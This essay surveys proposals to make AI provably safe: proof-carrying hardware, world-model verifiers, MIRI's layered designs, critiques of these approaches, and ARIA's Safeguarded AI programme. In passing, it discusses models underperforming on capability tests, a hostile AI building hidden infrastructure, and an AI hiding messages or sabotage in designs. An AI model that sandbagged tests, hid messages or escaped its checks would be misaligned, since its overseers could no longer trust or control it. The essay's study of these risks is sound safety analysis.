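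In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

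Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments.

An argument from limited capability has an advantage over tests of good behaviour. If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan, it doesn't matter what goals the model has, whether it recognises tests or who writes its instructions. In that respect the argument resembles a proof about a sandbox, but the evidence for the limit comes from tests and observation. A model might score lower on a capability test than it could, and someone might later give it better tools or find a better way to use it.

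The argument also applies only to particular models, and AI companies are working to remove the limits it depends on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in February 2026 and "low" in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) examined a different danger, that AI might speed up AI research. METR, which had access to extensive non-public data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, its developer has to show that the model won't do so or that something else would stop it, and the October reviewers found the evidence for both much weaker.

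## Proposals to require proofs of safety, and the objections

Some researchers want developers to supply proofs of safety before AI models become capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The physicist Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made the boldest version of this demand in their 2023 paper "Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

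Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the one thing a more intelligent adversary can't fake. An AI may be far better than people at hacking, persuading or passing tests, but it can't prove a false theorem, and a simple program can check its proofs. People could therefore use a proof from an AI they don't trust. Tests don't give this protection against an attacker. The bugs in Lean's kernel weaken the argument slightly, since an AI may get a faulty checker to accept an invalid proof of a false theorem.

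### Hardware that refuses unproved programs

The proposal extends proof-carrying code, which researchers have used to show that eBPF programs handle memory safely. Tegmark and Omohundro want the proofs to cover whatever society requires of a powerful program, and want "provably compliant hardware" to check them. Such a chip would run only programs with a valid proof, and an aircraft would reject commands to fly into a building. The hardware would also enforce rules on who may change the requirements, for example by a vote.

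They give the example of terrorists who use AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to synthesise its DNA and release it from drones. Under their scheme, each step would need a proof of safety. Without one, the chips wouldn't run the design program, the synthesiser wouldn't make the DNA and the drones wouldn't take off. The law would resemble drug regulation, which requires a company to show that a product meets certain standards before selling it, but the hardware would enforce the standards automatically. The rules would cover nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then the chips that run AI and the factories that make those chips.

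Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect anyone to verify today's language models, whose inner workings they consider too messy. They expect that most of the powerful programs with proofs won't be neural networks. AI would discover useful algorithms, perhaps extract them from a trained network, and rewrite them as ordinary code with a proof. That extraction looks harder now than it did in 2023. Jack Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that his interpretability team at Anthropic was moving away from seeking a complete account of a model's mechanisms, which had proven difficult. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a testing tool with about a million users, doubts in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the rewritten code could match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

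Omohundro went further in 2024. He expected AI tools for cyberattacks to spread until teenagers could download them, and concluded that all software and hardware would have to be proved correct and secure before anyone could have confidence in it. There is some evidence that proofs stop real attackers. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme, cites a project by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Experts attacked several systems built from verified components, including a manned helicopter, and the components withstood the attacks. This shows that proof can produce secure software, but it doesn't show that proof is the only way to do so.

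Proven hardware also protects people only if dangerous AI has to use it. One of Omohundro's critics suggested that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure underground or in space. Omohundro agreed that hidden AI was potentially a huge problem, and said his final design requires every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure. He also pointed out that a capable open model already ran on a $90 computer. Nobody can recall every such computer and replace it with one that checks proofs.

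The hardware would rely heavily on cryptographic signatures, which usually rest on unproved assumptions. Omohundro would rather use cryptography that needs no such assumptions, though he admits it is less convenient. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 make reliance on unproved assumptions a practical concern.

### Checking an action before it happens

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a broader family of methods. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the seventeen authors. A "guaranteed safe" system has three parts besides the AI itself:

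- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the AI or its output meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose an AI controls the gate of a small reservoir. The specification is that the water level must never exceed 10 metres. According to the world model, the gauge is wrong by at most 0.1 metres and the streams raise the level by between 0 and 0.5 metres an hour. A fully open gate lowers it by 0.5 metres an hour, and a half-open gate by 0.25.

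The gauge reads 9.5 metres, and the AI proposes to keep the gate shut for the next hour. The true level could be 9.6 metres, and the streams could add 0.5, so the verifier calculates a possible level of 10.1 metres and rejects the plan because this exceeds the 10-metre limit. The AI then proposes to open the gate halfway, which would limit the rise to 0.25 metres and keep the level at or below 9.85. From there, a simple backup controller can stop any further rise by opening the gate fully, so the verifier approves the plan. "The level is at most 10 metres" works like a loop invariant, because every approved action preserves it and the backup controller can always preserve it too.

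This proof doesn't depend on how the AI chose the plan. The AI could be a neural network that nobody understands, or even one that is trying to flood the valley, as long as it can affect the gate only through plans that the verifier has approved. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore don't require the AI to be interpretable. Their scheme resembles the filter that Melo and colleagues put around a model, but their verifier judges an action by its predicted consequences.

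The example also shows what can go wrong. A storm might raise the level by 0.8 metres an hour, faster than a fully open gate can lower it. The specification doesn't mention the village downstream, which the open gate might flood. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitors that check whether the model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system that relies on weaker assumptions. A monitor at the reservoir would detect the storm, but would help only if someone had planned a response, such as a second gate.

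The guarantee can account for the chance that the world model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a plan that is proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of one in a million per hour, the reservoir's guarantee would hold for ten years with a probability of about 92%. But by the 3/n bound, justifying that ε from observation alone would take three million hours, or about 340 years, without the model failing.

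### Proving only the top layer

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had already argued in 2013 that AI that improves itself definitely wouldn't work without a proof of correctness, and "might work" with one. It warned that even with a proof, people could never be certain that the specification captured everything they cared about or that the proof contained no mistake. MIRI thought a specification of "friendliness" would be much harder to write than one for security, because it involves philosophy, at which people are "notoriously bad".

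MIRI didn't expect anyone to verify an entire AGI, and suggested that early systems might have several layers, with only the top one, which controls the others, designed for a proof. This would make the proof more manageable, but the top layer would still act on information from the lower layers. If the reservoir had a camera and a neural network in place of a gauge, a perfect top layer could approve a disastrous plan because the network misread the water level. The proof would need a bound on the network's error, just as it needed one on the gauge's.

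MIRI's argument shows that a proof can give more confidence and that the stakes justify seeking it. It doesn't support the much stronger claim that an unproved system definitely won't work, because it leaves open the possibility that such a system is safe.

### The objection that proofs are about symbols

Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay is the most detailed attack on these proposals. He accepts that proofs can establish facts about mathematical models, but argues that they can't give strong guarantees about what AI systems do in the physical world.

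One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the lander's software wouldn't fail because of certain internal faults. They had no proof that the spacecraft would land, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis he cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software. If that is right, eliminating every software fault would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

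His other main example is the DNA synthesiser. To prove that a new virus is harmless, he argues, one would have to simulate it in a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate data about the body at the start. Google researchers produced 1.4 petabytes of data when they mapped just one millionth of a brain. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this point, noting that even perfect laws of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that have to come from observation.

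Omohundro replied that nobody needs to predict what a sequence will do. A biosafety board could approve sequences and sign them cryptographically, and the synthesiser would refuse to make anything without a signature. The proof would cover only the machine, including a mechanism that erases its keys if someone tampers with it. This would be much easier to prove, but it promises less than the claim Dickson was criticising. The 2023 paper said that AI wouldn't synthesise designs unless they were "provably safe for humans", so Dickson had good reason to read it as a promise about the designs themselves. Under Omohundro's scheme, the safety of the sequences would depend on the board's judgement, and the synthesisers people already own would remain unrestricted.

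David Manheim, another AI safety researcher, thought Dickson's criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro was somewhat reasonable, though uncharitable, but objected that Dickson treated Dalrymple and colleagues as making the same claims. Manheim argued that the simulations of human bodies Dickson describes are unnecessary, because Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a synthesiser that provably can't make certain listed pathogens. Another commenter added that Dalrymple and colleagues accept bounds on probability, whereas Dickson describes the goal as a failure rate of zero. Both objections are fair, but Dickson also quotes a more ambitious passage from Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, which proposes to keep the "risk of harmful applications" of any sequence below a set bound. Calculating that risk requires a good deal of biology.

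Omohundro also pointed out that some things about a physical system can be proved without simulating it. Take a mass m on a frictionless spring of stiffness k, at distance x from its resting point and moving at speed v. The energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² stays constant. Since ½mv² can't be negative, the mass can never be farther than √(2E/k) from its resting point. But somebody has to find a quantity like E, just as somebody had to find the invariant for the summation loop. A critic answered that such neat simplifications are very unlikely for something like a brain-sized neural network. Omohundro agreed that intelligent behaviour would be hard to predict in detail, but thought people could still prove that a system stays within set limits.

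Dickson also objected that a customer who receives a valid proof about a synthesiser still has to establish that it describes the synthesiser in front of her, with no hidden changes to its circuits. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the hardware. Ammann lists matching a proof to a machine among the open problems for the British programme, and suggests that work on supply-chain security and on proofs that reveal no private data may help.

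### Where the difficulty goes

Hatfield-Dodds objects that the three-part scheme moves the problem without solving it, because a developer who can't show that an AI is safe must instead show that the world model is accurate, which may be just as hard. He would rather people studied the threats directly, by listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen.

The reservoir example partly supports his view. Proving that 9.6 + 0.5 exceeds 10 is trivial, and most of the work is establishing from rainfall records that the streams never add more than 0.5 metres an hour. For a power grid with thousands of generators, however, engineers might understand every part and still be unable to predict how the parts behave together. A proof could help a great deal there, but much less with a chatbot's advice, because the main uncertainty is what readers will do with the advice.

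Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI has to predict the world well to carry out a complicated plan against humanity, so if such an AI is possible, an accurate enough world model is possible too. This second argument is weaker, because the AI only has to know enough to make one plan work, while a proof of safety has to cover every way the AI could cause harm. The AI's knowledge might also be stored in a neural network in a form people couldn't audit.

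For human behaviour, they suggest a model that lists everything people might do without predicting which they will choose. Like any over-approximation, this raises false alarms. If the model lets any pedestrian step into the road at any moment, a car may pass verification only if it stays parked.

Dalrymple gave a further answer in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026). He expects the world model to consist of scientific theories, which are usually short enough for people to understand, even if the proofs built on them are too complex for anyone to follow. Such a model might support a proof that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%, without having to predict the weather in fifteen years. He estimates that checking all the theories could take many thousands of scientists, with help from AI.

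### Proving that a program harms nothing anywhere

A reader of Dickson's essay who supports proof-carrying code described a limit that applies even when everything is software. Engineers can hope to prove that a program meets its specification for every input, but the program could still send a database server a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown bug in the server. The program's specification doesn't forbid those requests, so a proof that ruled out the harm would need a model of every system the program might contact, including undiscovered bugs.

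A sandbox like `simulate` avoids the problem by letting the program contact nothing, which also makes it useless for many jobs. Omohundro's broader plan is better because it would prove that the server can withstand any series of requests. Each owner would then need a specification only for her own system. But unproved servers would still be at risk, and Omohundro expects a dangerous period in which attackers exploit them. The approach also works less well outside computing, because nobody can rebuild the human body to withstand every virus.

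A specification can also leave room for sabotage. Omohundro wanted AI systems to design bridges and prove that the designs follow the rules engineers use. Another critic replied that those rules work because engineers want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could probably follow every rule and still make it collapse by exploiting something the rules don't cover.

In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple proposed specifications with exactly one solution, so that an AI couldn't choose between designs to hide a message or a weakness. If an AI had to design a face mask, the specification would give its cost, weight and efficiency, followed by perhaps fifty tie-breaking criteria such as the smoothest possible shape. The AI would have to prove that no other design met the specification as well. The single solution could still be harmful, so people would need to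 audit the criteria. Dalrymple estimates that tasks suited to this method generate between 5% and 12% of GDP.

Companies would therefore have strong reasons to use AI without such restrictions for everything else. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a short loop is enough to turn AI that only answers questions or writes tools into an agent. A user can ask it for the best next action, have a robot carry out the answer, and repeat. Omohundro replies that the robot should have a gatekeeper that blocks any action without a valid proof. That only protects people from robots that have gatekeepers, so the proposal again depends on everyone adopting it.

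### A British programme changes course

The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple started it. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so help persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

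ARIA has since changed much of the plan. In November 2025 it cancelled a competition to fund a team that would train specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for writing, storing and checking proofs.

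ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, which it had hoped would demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than an open chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, that plan assumed that developers might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available, which turned out to be wrong. ARIA allowed first-round projects to finish, including one on supply chains for medicines.

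Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple, who remains an adviser, told The Cognitive Revolution that he still considers the original approach technically possible but no longer politically feasible. He now hopes that trustworthy AI systems will use the tools to prove things to one another and cooperate against hostile ones.

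In August 2026 ARIA moved the programme from a research area called Mathematics for Safe AI to one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. In a note added to Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), which had defined the old area, ARIA states that the area's remit continues in full and that the move affected no active funding. The programme is funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that some theoretical projects have closed, others are still active, and cybersecurity funding remains open. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

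### Which forecasts have come true

In 2024 Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026. He thought this would quickly lead to many uses in safety. The experts' forecast was, if anything, too cautious, since AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Omohundro's prediction has come true for some kinds of software. AI has written proofs for widely used libraries and for the code behind Signal, and it helped two researchers verify an operating system kernel in 102 days.

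Dickson agreed in 2024 that AI would help with the proofs themselves, but he predicted that major AI support for verification against serious AI threats would come only with superintelligence, if at all. That now looks too pessimistic for cyberattacks. He was more accurate in expecting models and specifications to hold verification back. Tolmach and Klaus now consider them the bottleneck.

His doubts about the physical world have also held up so far. In the 2026 interview, Dalrymple said that Safeguarded AI's work on world models was still mostly theory and had produced nothing that people could try. He expected useful tools for systems such as power grids and supply chains by the end of 2027. Omohundro's synthesiser that makes only signed sequences doesn't need those tools, because its proof requires no model of what DNA does in the body.
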